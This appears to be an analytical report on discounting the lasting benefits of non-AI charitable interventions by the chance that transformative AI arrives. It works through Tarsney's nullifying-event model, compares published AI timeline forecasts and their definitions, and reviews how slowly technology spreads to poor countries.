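# Using AI Timeline Forecasts to Discount the Lasting Benefits of Non-AI Interventions

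## What the calculation does and what it needs

Forecasts of when a given kind of AI system will exist can affect decisions that have nothing to do with AI. A vaccination campaign, a court reform or a crop-breeding project costs money now and produces benefits over decades. If AI transforms the world during that time, some of the later benefits may never arrive, or may be ones the world would have had anyway. A funder who expects *transformative AI* soon (AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did) therefore has a reason to discount those later benefits, using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. EA Forum's *Consequences of AI timelines*, a topic page on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, lists how much to discount delayed effects among the things that depend on one's forecast.

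### A ten-year example

Suppose a programme does one unit of good a year for ten years, and each year carries a 10% chance that its benefits stop for good. The chance that they are still running is 90% in year one, 81% in year two, 59% in year five and 35% in year ten. Those ten probabilities add up to 5.86, so the programme can expect to keep about 5.9 of its 10 units. (The sum treats a year's unit as lost if the event falls in that year. The more generous convention, in which the programme still delivers that year's unit, gives 6.5.)

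The *benefit stream* is the good an intervention does in each future year if nothing interrupts it, which in this example is one unit a year for ten years. A *nullifying event* interrupts the stream by making the world the same from then on whether or not the intervention took place. The *hazard rate* is the probability that this event occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before, here 10%. The *survival curve* gives the probability that the event has not occurred by the end of each future year, which is 90% for the first year, 81% for the second, 73% for the third and so on. The *retained share* is the value of the stream with the hazard counted divided by its value without the hazard, here 59%. The *persistence discount* is one minus the retained share, here 41%.

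In general, write b(t) for the benefit in year t, h(t) for the hazard rate in that year and S(t) for the survival probability. Then:

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

Value = b(1)S(1) + b(2)S(2) + b(3)S(3) + …

Retained share = value ÷ (b(1) + b(2) + b(3) + …)

The discount depends as much on when the benefits arrive as on the hazard. A programme that delivered all ten units in year one would keep 9.0 of them, while one that delivered them all in year ten would keep 3.5. Extending the programme does not avoid the discount. At a constant 10% hazard, one unit a year forever is worth only 9 units in total, because each year's unit is worth 10% less than the previous year's.

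A common shortcut is to replace the curve with a deadline at the forecast's median date, counting all benefits before it in full and none after it. *Enough about AI timelines*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that this leads people to abandon projects that might peak in 2029 for faster and worse ones, when they should sum the impact over the whole project, including the worlds in which AI comes later than the median. In the ten-year case, the median falls between years six and seven, so a deadline there keeps 6 units, which happens to be close to the full sum. But for a programme that produces benefits only in years seven to ten, the deadline gives zero, while the full sum gives 1.6 of 4 units.

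### Where the idea comes from

Christian Tarsney built the model behind this arithmetic in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, published in *Synthese* in 2023. Longtermism is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the very distant future. Tarsney used the model to test the objection that nobody can predict such effects well enough for them to count.

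He considers efforts to put the world into a better state in the hope that it will stay there. Such an effort matters for long only if the better state lasts and the worse state would also have lasted without the effort. People tend to forget the second condition. If the world would soon have reached the better state anyway, the effort only sped up the change.

Tarsney's nullifying events come in two kinds. A negative event destroys the good state, as when pandemic research saves civilisation but a war ends it thousands of years later. A positive event brings the good state about regardless of the intervention. For example, without the research, humanity might die out, but another intelligent species might then evolve on Earth and build its own civilisation. After either kind of event, the state of the world no longer depends on what the research achieved. Positive events count because the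 model measures the difference an intervention makes, not how well the world is doing. AI could likewise end a health programme's benefits either by causing a catastrophe that kills the people it serves or by designing a cheap cure for the disease it prevents.

In the model, r is the expected number of such events a year, and e^(−rt) is the probability that none has occurred by time t (the continuous version of multiplying by a fixed factor, such as 0.9, each year). Tarsney multiplies that probability by the value at stake at time t, adds up the results over all future time, and multiplies the total by how much the intervention changes the probability of reaching the good state.

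Tarsney's worked example compares two uses of $1 million. The first is public health in poor countries, where saving a life costs about $3,000 and adds 30 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. The money therefore yields 10,000 quality-adjusted life years. The second is research on preventing pandemics that could end civilisation. Tarsney deliberately uses a conservative estimate of the research's effect. He supposes that all of humanity's labour for a thousand years would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, and credits $1 million with its proportional share of that increase, which is two chances in a hundred trillion.

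He values a civilisation that never leaves Earth at 6 billion quality-adjusted life years a year, or 600,000 such health programmes. Reducing the risk to it by two in a hundred trillion is therefore worth 0.000000012 of a health programme per year of survival. With a constant annual hazard r, the benefits last about 1/r years on average, so the research beats the health programme only if r is below roughly 0.000000012, a very demanding threshold. If humanity settles other stars, the value at stake grows with the cube of time and the threshold rises to about 0.000135. It is higher still, at 0.006, if humanity stays on Earth but $1 million buys a one-in-ten-billion reduction in risk and the future civilisation holds a hundred times today's value.

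Nobody knows r, and Tarsney argues that this uncertainty favours longtermism, because even a small probability of a vast and stable future is enough to dominate the expected value. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper gives a case in which three such probabilities, of one in a thousand, one in a thousand and one in a million, make the research worth over a hundred billion times as much as the health programme. Many philosophers distrust expected-value reasoning when the answer depends on such small probabilities. Tarsney concludes that the challenge to longtermism is serious but not fatal, and that it remains a real worry for anyone wary of relying on tiny probabilities of astronomical value.

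That verdict does not apply to a programme whose effects last thirty years. Multiplying value by survival probability still applies, as does his remark that the rate differs between interventions. He expects the rate to be higher for reforms of institutions and values than for preventing extinction, because later events can more easily undo such reforms or bring them about without the intervention.

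### From millennia to decades

Tarsney starts his calculation a thousand years from now because people can model the nearer future in detail, and his annual hazards are correspondingly small. At 0.000135 a year, the chance of a nullifying event within thirty years is 0.4%, which is too small to matter to a health funder. A hazard of several percent a year is hundreds of times larger and reduces a programme's expected benefits while its first beneficiaries are still young.

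The sources of the hazard also change. His r combines wars, engineered pathogens, new species and the arrival of civilisations from elsewhere in the universe. He says that plausible estimates of how often such civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude, so he reports results for a wide range of rates and lets readers choose. For questions about AI over the next few decades, a single named event accounts for most of the hazard, and people publish forecasts of it that may be poor but can be used in the formula.

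The model assumes that nullifying events are independent of which intervention the funder picks, which limits what the borrowed version can cover. The assumption is safe for bed nets, because buying them does not change when transformative AI arrives. But research on AI safety or lobbying over chip exports might well change when it arrives or what follows, and the calculation would leave out the main effect of such work.

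Tarsney also holds r constant, partly for simplicity and partly to avoid favouring longtermism, and leaves time-varying rates for future work. He notes in a footnote that uncertainty about a constant rate already makes the effective rate fall over time, because the longer the world goes without an event, the likelier it is that the rate was low all along. A constant rate is harder to justify for AI, because forecasts often give probabilities for several dates. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, another EA Forum post, gives perhaps a 25% chance that AI research and development is fully automated in under 2.5 years and 50% in under 5. If the hazard is constant within each half of the five years, those numbers imply a hazard of 10.9% a year in the first half and 15% a year in the second.

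A single forecast date is enough to calculate a constant annual discount rate. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a 2022 EA Forum post, took a forecast with a 50% chance of transformative AI within 18 years and solved (1 − x)^18 = 0.5, which gives x = 3.8% a year. The post calls this method naive and says a proper model would probably drop the constant and track the probability of survival year by year.

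This report compares very different programmes using two reference forecasts, both made with the same conversion. The *short forecast* is a 50% chance of arrival within 6 years, modelled as a constant hazard of 10.9% a year. The *long forecast* is a 40% chance within 24 years, modelled as a constant hazard of 2.1% a year. If arrival ended all benefits at once, the ten-year programme would keep 5.6 of its 10 units under the short forecast and 8.9 under the long one. The gap would be wider for a thirty-year programme, which would keep 7.9 of its 30 units (26%) under the short forecast and 21.9 (73%) under the long one.

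### The inputs, in order

The forecast has to come first because it defines the event that all the later inputs refer to. The *arrival date* is the date on which the AI system named in the forecast first exists. Full automation of AI research is a narrower milestone than a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution, and could come years earlier, so a user needs the forecast's definition as well as its numbers. Ideally, the forecast gives a cumulative probability for each year, written F(t), which is the chance of arrival by year t.

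The calculation also needs the *lag*, the number of years between the arrival date and the *nullification date*, when AI ends the intervention's benefits. A reader of the 2022 post objected that if transformative AI does not cause extinction, it might take years to affect the poorest countries much, so discounting by the chance of arrival overstates the loss. The author conceded that this weakened the conclusion and had been picturing a world that moved quickly to either collapse or economic growth of 20% a year or more. Another commenter doubted that the delay would be long enough to change much.

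The nullification date may also be never. The user therefore has to supply the chance, q, that arrival ends this particular benefit at all. With a lag of L years, the survival curve becomes:

S(t) = 1 − q × F(t − L)

where F is zero until the lag has run out. When q is below one, the curve levels off at 1 − q and does not sink to zero as Tarsney's does. The table shows how many of its ten units the ten-year programme keeps under some round values, chosen only for illustration.

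| Assumption about arrival | Short forecast | Long forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly ends the benefit, at once | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Certainly ends the benefit, after 5 years | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| Has a 50% chance of ending it, at once | 7.8 | 9.5 |
| Has a 50% chance of ending it, after 5 years | 9.3 | 9.8 |

A five-year lag restores about two-thirds of the value that the short forecast removed. Two people who share a forecast can disagree about the discount more than two people with different forecasts if they assume different lags, so for a programme this brief, the lag may be more useful to debate than the forecast.

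Some people think AI's arrival would increase an intervention's benefits instead of reducing them. The reader who raised the lag also suggested that a life saved today might be worth more if AI arrives, since the person could live longer and better. A survival curve cannot represent this because it never rises. Someone who holds this view has to enter larger benefits for the years after AI arrives, and the retained share can then exceed 100%.

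The fourth input is the intervention's benefit in each year. Published cost-effectiveness estimates often give a single total, such as Tarsney's 10,000 quality-adjusted life years. That total represents about 333 lives, each credited with 30 years, so most of the benefit comes well after the year in which the money is spent. The calculation needs yearly figures because it multiplies each year's benefit by the survival curve's value for that year.

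Finally, other discounts, for reasons such as rising incomes or the ordinary decay of a programme's effects, apply to each year's benefit in both totals behind the retained share, with and without the AI hazard. They make the persistence discount slightly smaller because they reduce the weight of distant years, which the hazard affects most. At 4% a year, the rate that the charity evaluator GiveWell reached by summing several components, the retained share in the original ten-year case rises from 59% to 61%. Some such rates already include an allowance for upheavals that would cut benefits short. If that allowance covers AI, the user has to remove the AI part before adding the hazard to avoid counting the same risk twice.

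## Choosing a forecast of AI arrival

The forecasts a funder could use in the formula have medians ranging from 2027 to 2098. Much of this spread arises because forecasters are predicting different events, though they also disagree about the pace of AI.

### What each forecast dates

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, runs two of the best-known questions on AI arrival. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) concerns a single program that can pass a modest Turing test (conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person), resolve ambiguous sentences, do the maths section of an American college-entrance exam and learn an old Atari game. *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) concerns a system that must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio against judges trying to expose it as a machine, and assemble a model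 car from written instructions. On 26 July 2026, Metaculus listed median forecasts of August 2028 for the weaker system and October 2032 for the general one.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast date is the year when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists, which could be later than the year when a company builds it.

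AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who publish at leading machine-learning venues about *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *FAQ* lists editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the latest, 1,580 researchers answered in December 2024, and the group published the results more than 18 months later, in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports them.

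The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an *automated coder* as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave new dates for the automated coder and added two more methods of estimating them. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) covered the *superhuman AI researcher*, the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

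| Event and source | Who answered | When | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | About 1,800 site users | July 2026 | August 2028 | None |
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | About 1,900 site users | July 2026 | October 2032 | None |
| Panel agrees AGI exists (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI experts; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2050; 2047 | It happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
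| High-level machine intelligence (AI Impacts, in Portfolio) | 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | 2042 | Science continues undisrupted (2023 wording) |
| All occupations automatable (AI Impacts, in Portfolio) | The same survey | December 2024 | 2098 | As above |
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | Kokotajlo; Lifland | April 2026 | Mid-2028; mid-2030 | None stated |
| Automated coder (Lifland and colleagues) | Kokotajlo; Halstead; Lifland | August 2026 | November 2027; January 2029; January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
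| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | AI Futures authors | November 2026 | "Likely" in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The coding and research milestones come early partly because of the kind of work they measure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI companies may well automate AI research before most other work, because it is mainly digital, has clear measures of success and is the work they know best. The paper says people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be fully automated within a few years. That automation would not by itself affect a non-AI intervention such as a clinic in Malawi.

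Wording matters even within a single survey. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, every occupation would be automatable, so the two AI Impacts dates ought to be close together. They are 56 years apart, and Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the publication Cybernews in which 22.3% of 103 researchers said AGI already exists, defined as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A forecast year for AGI is therefore of little use to a funder without the question and definition behind it.

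### Two common misreadings

The institute's panel gives a median of 2050, but only on the assumption that its event happens before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 80% × 50%, or about 40%. The panel's quartiles need the same correction. Its 25% by 2039 becomes 20%, and its 75% by 2065 becomes 60%. The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, that year is about 2057, so reading 2050 as an ordinary median brings the event forward by seven years or so. (The multiplication is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

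The AI Futures dates depend on a different kind of condition. In August, Lifland and colleagues clarified that their forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The earlier *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) lists what such an assumption can exclude: government or self-imposed slowdowns, major supply-chain disruptions, and catastrophes such as a pandemic or nuclear war. All of these could delay AI, so a forecast that excludes them gives earlier dates than the forecasters actually expect.

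A user can put the missing cases back. If p is the chance that nobody slows development down, then:

Chance of arrival by year t = p × (chance at full speed) + (1 − p) × (chance with a slowdown)

Lifland's August median for the arrival of the automated coder is January 2030. If a user puts the chance of a serious pause or restrictive law at 30%, and thinks such a measure would cut the chance of arrival by that date from 50% to 10%, the overall chance is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. The 30% and 10% are illustrative, and users have to supply their own figures because a full-speed forecast includes neither. The November post calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments took that advice, the condition attached to the 2027 date would no longer hold.

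Metaculus attaches no such condition to its two questions, so forecasters who expect regulation to delay AI should already have included that delay in their forecasts. Adjusting those forecasts for a pause would count the delay twice.

### How far the dates have moved

The researchers' dates have moved steadily earlier. AI Impacts' median for high-level machine intelligence was 2061 in the 2016 edition, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest, so it has gone from 45 years away to 18. The date for automating all occupations was 2164 in the 2022 edition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the report on the 2023 edition, puts it at 2116, and the latest edition puts it at 2098.

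Since then, Metaculus forecasts have drifted the other way, toward later dates. At the end of 2024, the median for weakly general AI was December 2026. It had moved to May 2027 by July 2025, and to 11 April 2028 in a copy that Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, stored in April 2026. By July 2026 it was August 2028, so the event has stayed about two years away for a year and a half. The forecast for the first general AI system moved from April 2030 in early 2025 to July 2032 that August and June 2033 around the end of October. It was back to September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki stored in March 2026, and was October 2032 in July. This drift does not contradict the survey, because the researchers gave their last answers just before it began.

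The discount depends more on the time remaining until AI arrives than on the date of arrival. Metaculus's median for the general system moved two and a half years later between early 2025 and July 2026, but about a year and a half passed in the meantime, so the median arrival was only about one year further away. With a constant hazard, moving the median from five years away to six raises what the ten-year programme retains from 5.0 of its 10 units to 5.6.

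The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later in 2025 and then earlier again in 2026. *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Some press coverage exaggerated the group's shift to later dates. According to a post by the group, preserved on Longterm Wiki, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent had compared old modal years (the single most likely year) with new medians, which usually fall later. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because AI coding agents had improved faster than they expected. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had contributed a more cautious forecast to *AI 2027*, says the *AI 2027* team moved gradually towards its position during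 2025 and then abruptly moved back.

The August revision was small, but the November one was large. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In even the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of a factor that high by November was under 4%. Lifland and colleagues also put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They published quickly, warned of possible modelling errors and relied heavily on one report about one company. In the newsletter *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi welcomes the shift towards earlier dates but still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little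 under 50%.

The institute's panel has changed its forecasts less. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 twice, nine months apart, on a ten-level scale where credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

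### The forecasters' record

Nobody can yet score a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2050. The record so far covers narrower events over a few years, and most forecasters have underestimated how soon those would happen. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 169 forecasters (described in a joint post by Hadshar and the institute). AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which the tournament's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and its subject experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

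The 2026 panel had a similar experience. The institute asked for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Length was measured by the time a human expert needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Another of the institute's 2026 reports, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the institute's median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

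*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) makes a wider comparison, covering 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders predicted within six months took six to eighteen months.

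Some bolder forecasts have also failed. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and marked four as missed. Two of the misses were that AI would write 90% of code and that AI would be smarter than any human, both by the end of 2025. The site chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions it can find, so its 20% success rate can't be generalized to all forecasters. Still, it is a reason not to correct for experts' overly late forecasts by adopting whatever date a chief executive gives.

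This record gives a funder some reason to suspect that the panel's 2050 is too late. The AI Impacts survey's date may also be too late, since its authors think it under-represents researchers at the leading companies, who now publish less. But a funder cannot convert errors on benchmarks into a number of years by which to move the date. A panel could badly underestimate progress in software and mathematics and still be right that outperforming strong professionals in *every* non-physical occupation will take decades. Forecasts also vary widely around the median. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between them, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty.

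### A rule for choosing

We cannot yet rank these groups' accuracy on distant dates from their track records, so the user should choose a forecast mainly by how it defines the event. The user should choose the one whose event is closest to what would end the benefit, and record how the two differ.

A scheme that trains programmers could lose most of its value once companies have an automated coder, so the AI Futures dates are relevant after an adjustment for possible slowdowns. For a scheme that trains accountants, the institute's AGI forecast fits better, because its definition covers all non-physical occupations. No published date fits bed nets well. Their benefit would end with a catastrophe or with a cheap replacement that reaches the families who use them, and AI may spread slowly to poor countries. The general AI forecasts are the closest available, but anyone using them should note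 that they predict when a system will exist, which is probably earlier than the nets' benefit would end.

The lag between AI being able to do a job and actually doing it could be long, even for office jobs. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only a 50% chance that it will be doing even half of those jobs within ten years after that.

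The written record should include the event, the date of the answers, any condition and whether the mismatch probably raises or lowers the result. If two forecasts fit equally well, it is usually better to use the more recent one, or one that gives probabilities for several dates. Averaging them makes sense only if they refer to the same event. A funder attached to a slow programme can always abuse the rule by arguing for the strictest definition, but recording the mismatch at least lets a critic see the choice and rerun the calculation with another forecast.

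### The two reference forecasts

The short forecast uses Metaculus's median date for the first general AI system, October 2032. That is six years from October 2026, so the forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival within six years, equivalent to a constant hazard of 10.9% a year. The forecast is for a system passing a set of tests, which could happen well before AI transforms anything, so it probably makes the discount too heavy. Assuming a constant hazard adds to this error by understating the chance of a late arrival. It implies a 75% chance by 2038, whereas in August 2025, when the median was July 2032, Metaculus's forecasters gave a 75% chance by December 2041.

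The long forecast comes from the institute's expert panel, whose corrected figure is a 40% chance by 2050. Over 24 years, that is 2.1% a year. Here the constant hazard fits the panel's other figures quite well, giving 24% by 2039, 56% by 2065 and 79% by 2100, against the panel's 20%, 60% and 80%. The panel's definition probably dates AI's arrival too late, the opposite error from Metaculus's, because AI could transform an economy without matching strong professionals in a few occupations, or before half the panel agreed that it had matched them.

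Some of the gap between the two reference forecasts therefore comes from their different definitions, and some informed forecasts fall outside their range. AI Impacts' date of 2042 falls between them, but its date of 2098 is later than the long forecast. The AI Futures Project expects AI much sooner than the short forecast does. In November it estimated a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, less than 14 months away. The short forecast gives about 12% for the same period. Anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's estimate and expects no slowdown would need a much higher hazard for the next few years than either reference forecast gives.

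## Deciding whether and when AI arrival ends a benefit

Neither reference forecast gives the date when a programme's benefits end. A rural road in Malawi carries the same traffic on the day the AI system first exists as it did the day before. Its benefits end only if something then happens to the people who use it, their need for it, or whatever keeps it in use.

### How arrival could end a benefit, or raise it

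*Do short AI timelines demand short giving timelines?*, an EA Forum post by a biologist who donates to charity, describes two extreme ways that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could turn out if it comes soon. If it goes horribly, the biologist will not be around to help anyone in 2040. If it goes wonderfully, nobody will need the help that badly. Both possibilities give the biologist a reason to donate to global health soon.

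In the bad outcome, the beneficiaries die, which ends the benefits of roads, schools and vaccines alike. This catastrophe could happen before technology spreads to poor countries. A user can therefore estimate its probability once and apply that estimate to every programme that serves people.

In the good outcome, the need disappears because people become rich or a new technology does the same job. *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people*, another EA Forum post, argues that anyone who expects AI to bring very fast growth should be much less excited about deworming and other programmes that raise incomes over many years. But wealth may remove only part of the benefit. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, as economists commonly assume, doubling incomes halves the value of a fixed cash gain but does not end it. New technology can remove the need more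 completely, as when a cheap cure replaces a prevention programme or AI repeats a research result that a funder paid for.

A benefit can also end while the need for it remains, because the mechanism that delivered it, such as a company, a law or a labour market, has stopped working. A course in data entry is worth little once firms stop hiring clerks, even if its graduates are still poor. Similarly, a food company might not keep a promise about cage-free eggs in a transformed economy.

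AI's arrival can also make earlier work more valuable. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable electricity and more than two-thirds lack dependable internet, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). A donor who connects such a school now lets its pupils use an AI tutor later. Fast economic growth could also make a tax on sugary drinks more valuable, since richer diets tend to cause more diabetes, which gives the tax more harm to prevent.

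The user enters such gains as larger benefits in the years after arrival, as with longer lives for people saved now. Suppose AI arrival ends none of the benefit and raises the ten-year programme's output from 1 unit a year to 1.5. The programme is then worth 12.2 units under the short forecast, compared with 10 if AI never arrives.

### Two inputs

The survival curve introduced earlier, S(t) = 1 − q × F(t − L), depends on the lag L and on q, the chance that arrival ends the benefit. For example, the short forecast gives a 69% chance of arrival within ten years. If q is 50% and the lag is five years, the chance that the benefit continues in year fifteen is 1 − 0.5 × 0.69, or 66%.

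q can also represent a partial loss. A 50% chance of losing the whole benefit has the same expected value as a certain loss of half of it, so the user can enter 50% for either.

All doubt about what arrival would do should go into q. Someone who suspects that AI will change little in poor countries should lower q but not also choose a later forecast or lengthen the lag, because that would count the same doubt three times. The forecast should cover only when the system will exist. The lag should be the best estimate of the delay between arrival and the end of the benefit, in the cases where arrival does end it.

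Different causes can end a benefit after different lags, but a single probability, q, and an average lag are usually enough. Suppose a road yields one unit of benefit a year for thirty years. AI arrival brings a 10% chance of an immediate catastrophe and a 45% chance that cheap cargo drones replace the road fifteen years later. Under the short forecast, calculating the two losses separately leaves 24.1 of the 30 units. Combining them into a q of 55% and a probability-weighted average lag of twelve years leaves 24.0.

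### The case for counting nothing after arrival

The harshest rule sets q at 100% and the lag at zero unless there is a specific reason to expect the benefit to last. Its defenders point out that most interventions work through today's economy and institutions. If human labour has lost most of its economic value, nobody can assume that a given employer, tax or ministry will keep operating as it did when the funder planned the programme.

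The rule can apply even if some effects persist, and some of those might be harmful. For instance, a law that protects a way of farming could keep it going long after better ones exist. If people have no idea whether the surviving effects will do more good or harm, their expected value is close to zero even though the effects themselves are not.

A cruder version of the rule counts only the first ten years of benefits, so the thirty-year road is worth 10 units under any forecast. This is close to the 7.9 units the full rule gives under the short forecast, but less than half the 21.9 units it gives under the long one.

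Critics reply that familiar arrangements survive in many plausible futures. AI might matter only about as much as the internet did. Even if it changes far more, most people alive ten years after it arrives will have been alive before it, and they will have kept many of their tastes and habits. Defenders answer that futures that sound nearly normal in a short description would probably be stranger in practice. If the shops on a high street employed nobody, for example, much else in the economy would have changed too.

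Part of this dispute comes from how arrival is defined. An AI that matters only as much as the internet is not transformative AI. But the two reference forecasts predict when narrower systems will arrive, and those systems could exist without transforming much. Anyone who uses these forecasts therefore has a reason to set q below 100%, even if they fully accept the rule for transformative AI.

The rule is most convincing for benefits that depend on an institution continuing to behave in a certain way, and weaker for benefits that are already part of someone's body. A child whose mother got enough iodine in pregnancy avoids a form of brain damage, whatever later happens to the charity, the salt producer or the health ministry. The rule allows for specific reasons like this one, though the child could still die in a catastrophe, and AI might make the advantage matter less.

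### What slows the spread of AI to poor countries

The main argument for a long lag, or a low q, is that the poorest countries may see little of AI's benefits for years. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), a report by the research group Rethink Priorities, examines the possible obstacles. Much of it concerns *absorptive capacity*, the skills, institutions and infrastructure a country must already have to use a new technology productively.

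In health care, for example, AI may speed up the search for drugs and help nurses diagnose tuberculosis, but somebody still has to train the nurses, stock the clinics and deliver the drugs. Companies also have little reason to develop drugs for people who cannot pay much. Neglected tropical diseases account for roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but less than 1% of research spending, and Rethink Priorities expects AI drug discovery to favour profitable diseases too unless funders pay for work on other diseases. Delays in delivery lengthen the lag. If nobody ever develops the drug, the need remains, so q should be lower.

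Useful technology can also spread without making a country rich. M-Pesa, the mobile-money service that began in Kenya, reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but the evidence that mobile money raised productivity across the economy is much weaker. Anyone who expects AI to end a programme's benefits by making everyone wealthy is assuming that AI will have a larger effect than mobile money has had.

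Bad government could permanently keep the wealth from AI out of ordinary people's hands. Rethink Priorities argues that automation may make rulers less dependent on their citizens' work, and so less willing to pay for schools and roads, while AI surveillance makes it easier to suppress protest. If so, poor people in a country with plenty of AI could still need the programme.

Trade has the opposite effect on some programmes. Poor countries have often grown by making goods for export with cheap labour, and automation in rich countries could remove that advantage. A scheme that trains garment workers could lose its value as soon as foreign buyers automate, even if no local factory ever uses AI. Call-centre work and data entry face a similar threat. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of existing jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with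 14.2% in high-income countries, but generative AI is only part of the automation that could undercut exporters. Poor countries could therefore lose jobs long before AI's benefits reach them.

### How fast earlier technologies spread

Measured delays for earlier technologies give a rough idea of how long the lag might be. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) examined 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extended this work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average of 41 years.

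Newer technologies have spread much faster. The average delay was 65 years for tractors, 49 for electricity, 14 for mobile phones, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Delays vary widely between countries. For electricity, the fastest tenth took 19 years or less and the slowest tenth took 71 or more. African countries adopted most technologies between 10 and more than 50 years after the global average.

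The averages may be too short for the poorest places. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* says the internet took about 20 years to reach lower-income countries, compared with 80 for the steam engine and 40 for electricity. Fink and colleagues' figure of 6 years for the internet includes rich countries and uses only the 43 countries for which their model gave usable estimates. For heart surgery and for kidney and liver transplants, the closest examples in their data to a new treatment, they found delays of 13 to 19 years, but those estimates cover only 16 to 24 countries.

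Countries also start using a technology long before its use becomes general. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up in how soon they adopted technologies while falling further behind in how intensively they used them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones, though one of their regressions gives 44%. They find that the gap has closed for recent mobile networks, with developing economies at 135% of the advanced level for 4G. But the 4G data count everyone who lives within range of a network, whether or not they can afford to use it.

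AI has so far followed the same pattern of a very fast start and shallow use. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* reports that ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days of its release, and according to the World Bank, middle-income countries supplied half its traffic within six months. Yet the World Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) reports that low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use and that 2.2 billion people are still offline.

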